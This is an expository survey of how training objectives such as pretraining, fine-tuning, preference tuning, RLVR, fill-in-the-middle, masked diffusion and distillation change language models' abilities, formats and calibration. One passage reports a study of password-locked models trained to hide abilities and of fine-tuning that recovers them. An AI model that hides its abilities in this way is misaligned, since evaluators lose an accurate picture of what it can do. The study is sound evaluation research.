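# Training objectives that changed what language models can do

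## Training objectives, and how to tell a change in ability from a change in presentation

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It gets its abilities from training, a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to raise a quantity chosen by the developers, or to lower it if it measures error. This quantity is called the training objective. It might be the probability the model assigns to the actual next word on a web page, or a reward for a correct answer to a maths problem. Most models in public use were trained on several objectives in turn.

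Every change of training objective alters a model's output somehow, but it is harder to establish whether the model's ability changed or only its presentation. Presentation is the style, tone, length or confidence of an answer, and it can change without affecting which tasks the model can do. Ability changes when the model solves tasks it could not solve before, or fails at tasks it used to solve. The two are easy to confuse because researchers have to judge both from the same written answers.

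The distinction between ability and presentation matters for a proposal about how to score AI systems. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) score a system working alone. An assistive metric scores how much better a person does with the system's help. If a student solves 50 problems out of 100 unaided and 70 with a tutoring program, the program scores 20 points, regardless of how many it could have solved by itself. Under the proposal, scoring systems this way would change their abilities as well as their manner, provided developers train on the score or use it to choose between models. If new objectives only change how answers are presented, an assistive metric would produce a more agreeable product with the same strengths and weaknesses. If they also change abilities, the choice of metric partly determines which abilities developers build and which they give up.

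### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining comes first. The model works through a huge body of text, and at each position the objective takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), lightly simplified, training maximises

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ) ]

where θ stands for the model's internal numbers, xₜ for the token at position t, and E for an average over the texts. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds −0.69 to the sum; a token at 0.01 adds −4.6. Truth does not enter into it. A popular falsehood counts for as much as a fact that turns up equally often.

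Pre-training produces a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested base models on maths and put eight worked examples before each question, because the models could not reliably follow a plain instruction to answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) calculates its objective the same way as pretraining but uses different text. The developer supplies instructions paired with example answers, and training raises the probability the model gives to each example answer given its instruction. This rewards the model for imitating the examples, with no added reward for an equally good answer in different words.

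Preference tuning trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of a single reference answer, so it suits qualities such as politeness or tone that no one answer can define. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) works in one stage and needs no separate reward model. Both methods optimise for approval, or an estimate of it. Accuracy improves only as far as judges notice it, and the objective does not include calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

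Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with a rule instead of a judge. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each final answer with a reference answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In the simplest form, the reward is 1 or 0 and depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning. The method depends on earlier training because reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book.

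Real pipelines are messier than this sequence. Developers typically alternate between post-training techniques and tests until the results meet their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and *What Broke & Why* notes that preference tuning often drops out of work on reasoning. One team did run all the stages in order and published the scores along the way. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe an open model from the Allen Institute for AI; its 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days to train, some 47 of them before post-training began. These are some of its percentage scores after each later stage:

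| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | After longer RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |

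Preference tuning raised the score on AlpacaEval, the chat benchmark, by almost ten points. RLVR then erased that gain but nearly doubled the score on following precise instructions. Factual recall, measured by PopQA, rose by four points and then fell by six. Noise does not explain these changes, because Ettinger and colleagues measured the typical variation between repeated runs at about 0.2 points for PopQA and 1.2 for AlpacaEval.

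### Capability profiles

The averages across the table's five rows are 58, 61, 62 and 67. They rise steadily, but they don't show a model's capability profile, which is its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across many tasks.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure a model's abilities in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They point out that a score of 79.8% on a maths competition is not enough to predict whether the model will solve a particular easy or hard problem. They therefore wrote 18 scales of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding of other minds, and had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on each. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To separate the scales, they count at each level only questions whose other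 demands are no higher than that level. In their illustration, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2. According to *ADeLe*, Microsoft's own account of the work, predictions based on such ratings were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o.

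Across 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length did better at logic, picking out relevant information and social understanding. The result for social understanding is based on only about 300 questions.

Some studies find smaller differences between profiles. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), the AI systems had similarly shaped profiles across eight dimensions and differed mainly in overall level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a single number per model predicts most benchmark scores well, though a related analysis found a second component, strong coding with weak vision and maths, that is common in Anthropic's Claude models. These studies compare finished systems whose developers run similar training stages on similar kinds of data, so one would expect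 similar profiles whether or not objectives matter. Finding out what an objective does requires an experiment that varies it.

### Same starting model, different objective

The Olmo scores do not isolate the effect of the training objective because each stage changed both the objective and the data. A controlled comparison keeps the starting model and the data fixed and changes only the objective.

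Bansal and colleagues came close to this. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch, saved copies along the way, and trained each copy on the same maths problems in several ways: SFT on one worked solution per problem, SFT on all the available solutions (about 23 each), reinforcement learning on the final answer alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, both kinds of SFT lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning hardly lowered them. The methods were not perfectly matched, since worked solutions carry more information than final answers, and a result at one billion parameters may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. Still, the starting model and the problems were the same, so neither can account for the difference.

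Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) ran a stricter version in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*. They fine-tuned a model on two sets of 7,377 solutions, identical byte for byte except that one marked the final answer with four hash signs and the other with a typeset box. The starting model scored 56 points lower when the prompt requested hash signs than when it requested a box. After training on the hash version, it scored 54 points higher with hash signs, while training on the boxed version left the gap unchanged. Both runs also reduced accuracy by about 15 points under a lenient grader. Without the boxed run, that loss could have been mistaken for an effect of the new marker.

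### Prompts and sampling settings

If a better prompt raises the untrained model's score to match the trained model's, training probably changed the model's presentation rather than its ability. The same is probably true if training lowers a score and a better prompt restores it.

Chang and colleagues applied RLVR to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and its score rose from 11.1% to 75.4%. The grader accepted a number only if it came after the four hash signs. Under a lenient grader, which took the last number in the response when the marker was missing, the gain was 4.6 points. Rewording the prompt, without any RLVR, raised the original model's score under the strict grader to 54.4%, a gain about two thirds as large as the one after RLVR. Human annotators who checked a sample of responses estimated the gain in correct answers at 2 to 5 points, with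 a margin of error that included zero. The lenient scores suggest that a small gain in ability is likely, but most of the 64-point rise came from putting answers in the format the strict grader required.

The same check applies to sampling temperature, which controls how far the model strays from its most probable tokens. At zero it always takes the top choice, and higher values let rarer ones through. If a model's answers become uniform after training, its probabilities may still contain the old variety, and a higher temperature may bring some of it back. In the GSM8K case, temperature made little difference, and the gap between graders remained when Chang and colleagues switched to always taking the top token.

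A prompt that fails to restore a behaviour is much weaker evidence about a model's abilities than one that succeeds. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, notes that a model may show an ability under one prompt but not another. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested this by training models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Further fine-tuning was effective at recovering the hidden abilities without the password, and could even recover abilities it had not targeted, but it was less reliable when good demonstrations were scarce.

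A change in presentation can also persist when the prompt is reworded, so persistence alone does not show that a model's ability has changed. When Chang and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, to put its answers in a box, it became much less likely to use hash signs when asked. Compliance had been 95% before training and fell by 35 to 74 points in four of five runs. Rewording the request in two ways did not help, but a grader that read the whole response regardless of format found almost no corresponding difference in correct answers.

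### Tasks outside the training data

A formatting habit raises a model's score only where the grader rewards that format. A skill should also show up on tasks with other subjects and other rules for answering, which researchers call transfer. Evidence of transfer, in either direction, makes it more likely that training changed more than style. A lack of transfer is only weak evidence against a real ability, since an ability can be narrow.

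Transfer also depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A gain or loss in one model is therefore weak evidence of what the objective does in general.

The grading problem also occurs on new tasks. On MATH500, a harder benchmark than the one used in training, one of Chang and colleagues' box-trained models appeared to lose 10.4 points when prompted to use hash signs. Under the grader that ignored format, it gained 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

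### Many samples from the earlier model

Suppose that a trained model solves a problem which the earlier model got wrong. The earlier model may have lacked the skill, or it may have had it and used it one time in fifty. A single attempt cannot separate these, so researchers take many and compute Pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts. If a model solves one problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails N times running with probability (1 − p)^N, and therefore

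Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The score for a whole benchmark is the average of this over its problems, and averaging can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A has p = 0.9 on 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has p = 0.05 on 90% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (N) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 22 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
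| 100 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

With one attempt per problem, A does twelve times better than B, but B is ahead from the 22nd attempt onwards. A reliably solves a narrower set of problems, while B solves a wider set unreliably. Which is more useful depends on whether anyone can pick the right answer out of a hundred. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole curve, from 1 attempt to 256. If training turns a model like B into a model like A, a benchmark with one attempt per problem will show a large improvement, even though the model now solves a narrower set of problems. Researchers dispute whether RLVR does this or adds new abilities.

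If c of n attempts on a problem are correct, the standard estimate of Pass@N is 1 − C(n−c, N)/C(n, N), where C(a, b) counts the ways of choosing b items from a. This is the share of all possible batches of N attempts, drawn from the n, that contain at least one success. One success in four attempts gives a Pass@2 of 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Using the raw success rate instead gives 1 − (1 − 0.25)² = 0.44, and this method underestimates Pass@2 on average. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer than N attempts. Two models' Pass@N curves may also cross by chance, so *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which pairs the models' results problem by problem and requires evidence that one model is better at a small N and worse at a larger one.

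When N is large, a model can get the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME maths competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a one in a thousand chance per attempt and would guess the right answer to about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. One correct final answer in a thousand samples therefore does not establish that the earlier model could do the mathematics.

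Reading the solutions partly solves this problem. Cheng and colleagues took 240 questions, drew 16 responses to each from Qwen3-14B before and after reinforcement learning on maths, and sorted the responses by strategy. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the earlier model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, the earlier model compared pairs of positions directly in all 16 attempts, while the trained model used binary search, a much faster method, in 11 of its 16. This may be a new skill, or the earlier model may already have used binary search too rarely for it to appear in the sample. A strategy that the earlier model uses 5% of the time would be absent from 16 attempts about 44% of the time.

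## Pretraining to fill gaps and to predict in any order

A model that starts using binary search after further training may already have been able to use it. Pretraining offers clearer cases of a training objective adding an ability, because some tasks depend on a probability that the ordinary pretraining objective never rewards the model for estimating well. A model trained only on that objective can fail almost completely at such a task, even if it is large.

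That objective doesn't use the text after a token, which suits a model that continues a text. It works poorly for a programmer who has written the beginning and end of a function and wants the lines in between, because those lines have to fit the code both above and below the gap.

### Filling a gap

A left-to-right model can use the text after a gap only if that text comes earlier in its input. *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (Bavarian, Jun and colleagues, 2022) met this condition by reordering the training documents. The method cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle piece to the end, with special tokens marking where each piece starts. "The cat sat on the mat" might become "The cat", "on the mat", "sat". The model still learns to predict each token from the earlier ones, but it has already processed "on the mat" when it predicts "sat". The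 formula of the objective is unchanged, but it now trains the model to predict the middle from the text on either side, written P(middle | prefix, suffix). To fill a gap, a program gives the model both sides, and the model generates text until it produces a token that marks the end of the middle.

Bavarian and colleagues found that training a model on many out-of-order documents did not make it worse at ordinary writing. They trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, once with half of the documents rearranged and once with none, for both code and prose. The two versions had the same left-to-right test loss and matched within error on standard benchmarks. In further runs, rearranging as many as 90% of the documents did no noticeable harm, but rearranging all of them did. Rearrangement probably does little harm because the model still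 predicts each of a document's three pieces from left to right, as if they were separate, shorter documents.

Models trained to fill gaps did much worse when the prompt order or the type of gap differed from their training. Models trained only with the suffix first filled 58.6% of single-line gaps in code when the prompt used that order, but 2.3% when the prompt put the prefix first. On gaps that began and ended at random characters, models trained on whole-line gaps filled 1.5%, compared with 32.1% for models trained on randomly cut gaps.

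At least at the scales of 2022, a model could learn to fill gaps during pretraining with no extra training, but adding the skill afterwards took half as much training again. Bavarian and colleagues took a model pretrained on 100 billion ordinary tokens and tried 16 ways of fine-tuning it on rearranged documents. Only one matched a model that had seen rearranged documents from the start. It needed another 50 billion tokens, with 90% of the documents rearranged and the full pretraining learning rate. Shorter fine-tuning gave a partial skill.

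### The reversal curse

The one-way objective also affects how models recall facts. Training on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" raises the probability of the description given the name, but the objective does not reward predicting the name from the description.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether models learn the reverse direction anyway. They invented celebrities so that no model could already know the facts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences put the description first, the largest GPT-3 model named the person from the description in 96.7% of tests. When they put the name first, it never named the person from the description, although it gave the description from the name half the time.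 Using larger models, adding more data and including other celebrities' facts in both orders did not help.

Given the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset, so different sampling settings or extra attempts would produce it only by luck. This is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a low score on a single attempt.

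The failure applies only to facts that the model learned in training. If the prompt contains "A is B", a model such as GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A", but it lacks a way to retrieve a stored "A is B" fact starting from B. A system that looks facts up and puts them in the prompt would largely avoid the problem.

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities they asked about. When asked to name the famous child of each of those parents, it succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten tries per question. This evidence is weaker because OpenAI's training data are not public, and later tuning may have taught GPT-4 to withhold personal information. But the Llama-1 base models, which had no such tuning, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

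Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the reversal curse without giving up left-to-right models. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed copy. Their model did far better on reversal tasks than a standard model trained with the same amount of computing.

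Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used a method that resembles fill-in-the-middle. Before each training sentence, they placed a copy with some of the words masked, such as "[blank] is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model then had to predict "Daphne Barrington" in the full sentence with the description already in its context. Without masked copies, Google's left-to-right model Gemma-3 4B still scored near 0% on reversed facts about fictional celebrities, so the reversal curse persisted in 2026. With them, it scored 45.0%. It reached only 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words, while a small model trained from scratch on an artificial set of relations reached 99.5%.

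In the most telling version, the masks never covered the name, and reversal accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets. The models answered reversed questions only if training had made them predict the name from the description, so they had not learned that facts work in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart, with no simple mathematical relationship between them. This suggests that the models store the fact as two separate entries, although the test could detect only linear relationships.

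### Masked diffusion

A more radical change is to drop the left-to-right order altogether. Evidence that this might help came early: *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model pretrained to fill in blanks, where Llama scored 0%. Masked-diffusion models extend this kind of training to the whole text. For each training passage, the procedure draws a number t between 0 and 1, replaces each token with a mask with probability t, and has the model predict all the masked tokens from the rest. The quantity to minimise is

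L(θ) = −E[ (1/t) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x̃; θ) ]

where x̃ is the partly masked passage and the sum runs over the masked positions. Dividing by t compensates for the larger number of terms when more tokens are masked. When t is close to 0 the model fills a few small gaps with text on both sides, and when t is close to 1 it has to write almost everything. To generate an answer, it starts from a row of masks, predicts them all, masks some of the predictions again (often the least confident) and repeats.

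Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model called LLaDA this way. To test reversal they used 496 pairs of adjacent lines from famous Chinese poems, asking for either the line that follows or the line that comes before. These are the percentages correct:

| Model | Next line | Previous line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 48.8 | 42.4 | 6.4 |
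| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 75.9 | 38.0 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 | 48.4 |

LLaDA's two scores are close together, as expected of a model trained with no preferred direction, but mostly because its forward score is so low. It trails GPT-4o by 34 points on the next line and leads it by 8 on the previous one. Its lead over Qwen2.5 on the previous line is 4.4 points on 496 pairs, which is small enough to be chance. The forward gap may not come from the objective, since the left-to-right models had far more training data.

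The same difficulty applies to LLaDA's lower scores on other tests. Compared with LLaMA3 8B, a left-to-right model from Meta, the LLaDA base model scored lower on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (49.8% against 57.6%), on PIQA, which tests physical common sense (74.4% against 80.6%), and on MBPP, a set of short programming problems (38.2% against 47.4%). It scored higher on GSM8K's word problems (70.7% against 53.1%). LLaMA3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens and LLaDA on 2.3 trillion, with a different mix of data, and Nie and colleagues attributed both LLaDA's strengths and its weaknesses to data.

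They also trained left-to-right models on LLaDA's data, which makes the comparison fairer. At one billion parameters, the two kinds of model differed only in the objective and what follows from it; at larger scales, their sizes also differed slightly. The two kinds performed about equally well across six benchmarks. The diffusion models improved faster with scale on GSM8K and on MMLU's knowledge questions. They lagged on PIQA, though by less as the models grew. The objective may therefore have caused the deficit on PIQA, but there is little sign that it reduced ability in general.

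A clearer drawback is that LLaDA needs more computation. A left-to-right model can store its intermediate calculations for earlier tokens and reuse them, because later tokens never affect them. LLaDA cannot do this, because any position may change at the next step. An earlier study estimated that a diffusion model needs 16 times as much training computation as a left-to-right model to reach the same likelihood. Nie and colleagues reply that likelihood is only an indirect guide to how well a model does tasks, and that the comparison is uneven because diffusion training optimises a bound on likelihood.

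LLaDA barely beat LLaMA3 at filling gaps in code, where one might have expected LLaDA's clearest advantage. It scored 73.8% to LLaMA3's 73.3%, with two worked examples in the prompt for each. It is hard to know without Meta's training data whether LLaMA3 was trained on rearranged documents or learned the task from the examples.

It is also less obvious than it looks why masked training helps with reversal at all. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that masking the first word of "A is B" trains the model to recover A from a B on its right. The reversed question, "B is …", puts B on the left, an arrangement that never occurred in training. Their explanation, worked out for a model with a single layer, is that B's contribution to the score for A is a product

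α × Y

where Y measures how strongly B suggests A, regardless of position, and α is the attention that the blank pays to B, which does depend on position. Training on the forward sentence increases Y. The reversed question can then draw on the same Y, provided that α does not collapse when the order changes.

They tested this by training one-layer models on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital. When asked for the lowercase letter with the order reversed, masked-diffusion models were right 34% to 56% of the time, depending on sequence length, and a left-to-right model was right 0% of the time. The masked-diffusion objective made reversal possible, but how well it worked depended largely on the architecture. When the researchers changed only how the masked-diffusion model represents position, reversed accuracy at a length of ten tokens ranged from 11.5% to 99.8%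 depending on the method, while forward accuracy stayed above 98%.

This is consistent with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found, because they compared predicting B from A with predicting A from B, while Jeon and colleagues consider only predicting A from B, in two word orders. Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaDA on parent–child facts in one order. The probability of the right answer to the reversed question rose steadily but stayed below that for the forward question. As of 2026, then, masked diffusion weakens the reversal curse but does not remove it.

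### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Distillation keeps the left-to-right order and changes the target at each position. A larger model, the teacher, processes the same text, and the smaller student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all the possible next tokens, or for the likeliest of them. The loss at one position is

D(P_T ‖ P_S) = Σᵢ P_T(i) log( P_T(i) / P_S(i) )

where P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token i. It is zero when the two agree.

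Suppose the text reads "She poured a cup of tea". For the last word, the teacher assigns a probability of 0.5 to "tea" and 0.4 to "coffee", and the student assigns 0.2 to each. In both kinds of training, the push on the student's score for a word equals the target minus the student's probability. Ordinary training has a target of 1 for "tea" and 0 for everything else, so it pushes "tea" up by 0.8 and "coffee" down by 0.2. Distillation uses the teacher's probabilities as targets, so it pushes "tea" up by only 0.3 and also pushes "coffee", a reasonable alternative, up by 0.2.

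Developers often add the two losses together, as in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) and *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which makes it hard to see what each contributes. Yuan, Li and Xu (2026) separated them in *Let the Data Decide*. They started from one 24-billion-parameter model, cut down from DeepSeek V3, and trained it further on the same 100 billion tokens, once with the ordinary next-token loss and once with distillation from DeepSeek V3.1. In a third run, they used the ordinary loss on mathematics and code and distillation on everything else. The table gives some of the percentage scores.

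| Benchmark | Starting model | Next-token loss | Distillation | Split by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 39.0 | 44.0 | 39.7 | 43.7 |
| MATH (four examples in the prompt) | 40.2 | 43.4 | 40.6 | 43.6 |
| MATH-500 (no examples, 128 attempts) | 68.0 | 84.4 | 68.4 | 83.2 |
| HumanEval (programming, 1 attempt) | 19.5 | 29.6 | 22.8 | 28.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 50.6 | 53.0 | 54.8 | 58.4 |
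| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 50.7 | 51.6 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 54.2 | 54.7 | 55.5 | 55.3 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.2 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 80.4 |

The model trained with the next-token loss did better on difficult exam questions and mathematics, while the distilled model did slightly better on common sense, factual recall and reading. Results on programming were mixed. Yuan and colleagues relate the pattern to how predictable each kind of text is. On code, the teacher put most of its probability on the token that actually came next, while on general text it spread its probability over many more options. Distillation can therefore add more where several continuations are reasonable. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for small GPT-2 models. Distillation reached a given loss in fewer steps than ordinary training,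 and the saving was largest on the least predictable text.

The split run supports this reading, since it kept most of the advantages of both objectives and beat both on MBPP. However, it did worse than either on RACE, a reading test. Choosing the objective token by token, according to the teacher's probabilities, worked less well than the crude division by subject.

The next-token model's advantage in mathematics varies with the test and the distillation setup. On MATH-500, with one attempt and no examples, it scored 13.0% and the distilled model scored 3.2%. With four worked examples in the prompt, on the benchmark from which MATH-500 comes, the scores were 43.4% and 40.6%, so much of the fourfold gap on the first test probably reflects the prompt and the sampling settings. The gap at 128 attempts is harder to dismiss, even though Yuan and colleagues give two figures for the distilled model,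 68.4% and 63.0%. But that gap disappeared when they used only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at each position instead of 256. The distilled model then scored 85.0%, level with the next-token model.

The starting model also matters. The researchers had already trained it by distillation on 1.4 trillion tokens while shrinking it, and another 100 billion barely changed its mathematics scores. It may have had little left to learn from distillation. Distillation's own advantages are mostly a point or two, and some could be noise because each objective had only one training run.

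*Where Should a Document Live* (2026) reports the opposite result in a different setting. It describes training small add-on modules for Qwen3-8B, each to hold the contents of one document, either by distillation or with the next-token loss. Distillation scored higher on all five sets of questions, averaging 64.6% against 60.9%, and its biggest lead was on financial questions that require reasoning (49.0% against 41.3%). But the next-token loss was applied to text the teacher had written, so both methods learned from the same source, and distillation passed on more of what the teacher had computed. Yuan and colleagues used an existing corpus, where a well-chosen step in a proof or a program may be better than anything the teacher would have predicted.

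## Preference tuning and the loss of calibration

Under the pretraining objective, a model scores best if it gives each possible next token the probability with which that token really occurs. If "tea" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time, the best probability for "tea" is 0.7, and any other value lowers the model's average score. Pretraining therefore rewards accurate probabilities, at least for the next token. Preference tuning does not reward this accuracy and can push the probability of a preferred answer towards 1 whether or not the answer is true.

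### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level of confidence. On a multiple-choice question, researchers usually take the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. The largest is the model's confidence in its answer. Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and badly by the other, and that users see only the text, not the probabilities.

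Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right (75%), and 40 with a confidence of 0.5, of which 18 are right (45%). Then

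ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.45 − 0.50| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

A low ECE does not make a model's confidence useful. If the model above, which got 63 answers right, had claimed a confidence of 0.63 for every answer, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used that figure to tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score deals with this by averaging the squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. The original model scores 0.226 and the one that always claims 0.63 scores 0.233, so the original has the better Brier score despite its worse ECE.

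A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.65 for the original model and 0.5, or chance level, for the constant-confidence one. Rescaling the confidence figures without changing their order can lower ECE but never changes AUROC. The two measures together therefore help show whether training has removed a model's information about its own errors or only distorted its confidence figures.

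### Before and after preference tuning

Base models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated, provided the prompt listed the options by letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, so even a base model's calibration depends on the form of the question.

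OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 was the first well-known evidence that preference tuning can harm calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training. This comparison does not show which stage of post-training was responsible, however, and developers have published little on calibration since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. Most of the later evidence comes from open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

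Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured expected calibration errors of 0.14 to 0.20 in four aligned models on a mixture of exam questions. They call the problem universal, but they chose these four models for their poor calibration, and Meta's official Llama-3.1-8B was fairly well calibrated in the same tests. They also describe one of the four, Vicuna-7B, as trained with RLHF, while Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, list Vicuna among models built with supervised fine-tuning. If Mukobi and colleagues are right, preference tuning cannot have caused Vicuna's overconfidence.

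Supervised fine-tuning can make calibration worse. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. Calibration got worse on all three of their tests: predicting ordinary text, recalling facts and answering MMLU questions. Fine-tuning on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, did less harm, and after one pass through it the model was better calibrated on MMLU than before fine-tuning. They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model and found no significant further harm.

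That result is weaker evidence that RLHF is harmless than it seems. The model's calibration was already poor, so RLHF had less room to worsen it. The RLHF run also used LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small number of extra ones. When Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for supervised fine-tuning, calibration hardly worsened as training went on, so LoRA may also explain why the RLHF run did no harm.

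Mukobi and colleagues also started from LLaMA-7B, but applied RLHF to both the base model and an instruction-tuned version. They measured the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU. Lower is still better on this measure, but its values are not comparable with an ECE.

| Stage | Starting from the base model | Starting from the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 0.0212 | 0.0081 |
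| After RLHF | 0.0162 | 0.0102 |
| After SuperHF | 0.0158 | 0.0050 |

RLHF slightly improved the base model's calibration, but that run did not significantly raise the reward model's score, so it is poor evidence about what successful preference tuning does. When RLHF started from the instruction-tuned model, it did raise the score, and calibration got slightly worse. The table also contradicts Zhu and colleagues on instruction tuning, which here reduced the calibration error by more than half. Both teams used LLaMA-7B and MMLU, so the difference most likely comes from the choice of training examples, although the teams also measured the error differently.

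Mukobi and colleagues propose SuperHF, which uses the same kind of reward model as RLHF but optimises against it differently. The language model generates 16 answers to a prompt and is trained to imitate the one the reward model scores highest, with a penalty for drifting from its original probabilities. Starting from the instruction-tuned model, SuperHF raised the reward score by more than RLHF did and improved calibration, so training towards preferred answers evidently doesn't have to make a model overconfident.

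### How a preference becomes a certainty

The formula for RLHF suggests how overconfidence can arise. In the ideal case, which Mukobi and colleagues set out, RLHF turns the original model's probability p₀(x) for an answer x into

p*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(R(x) / β) / Z

where R(x) is the answer's reward, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under the usual training method for reward models, a gap of 1 between the rewards for two answers means that about 73% of people prefer the better one.

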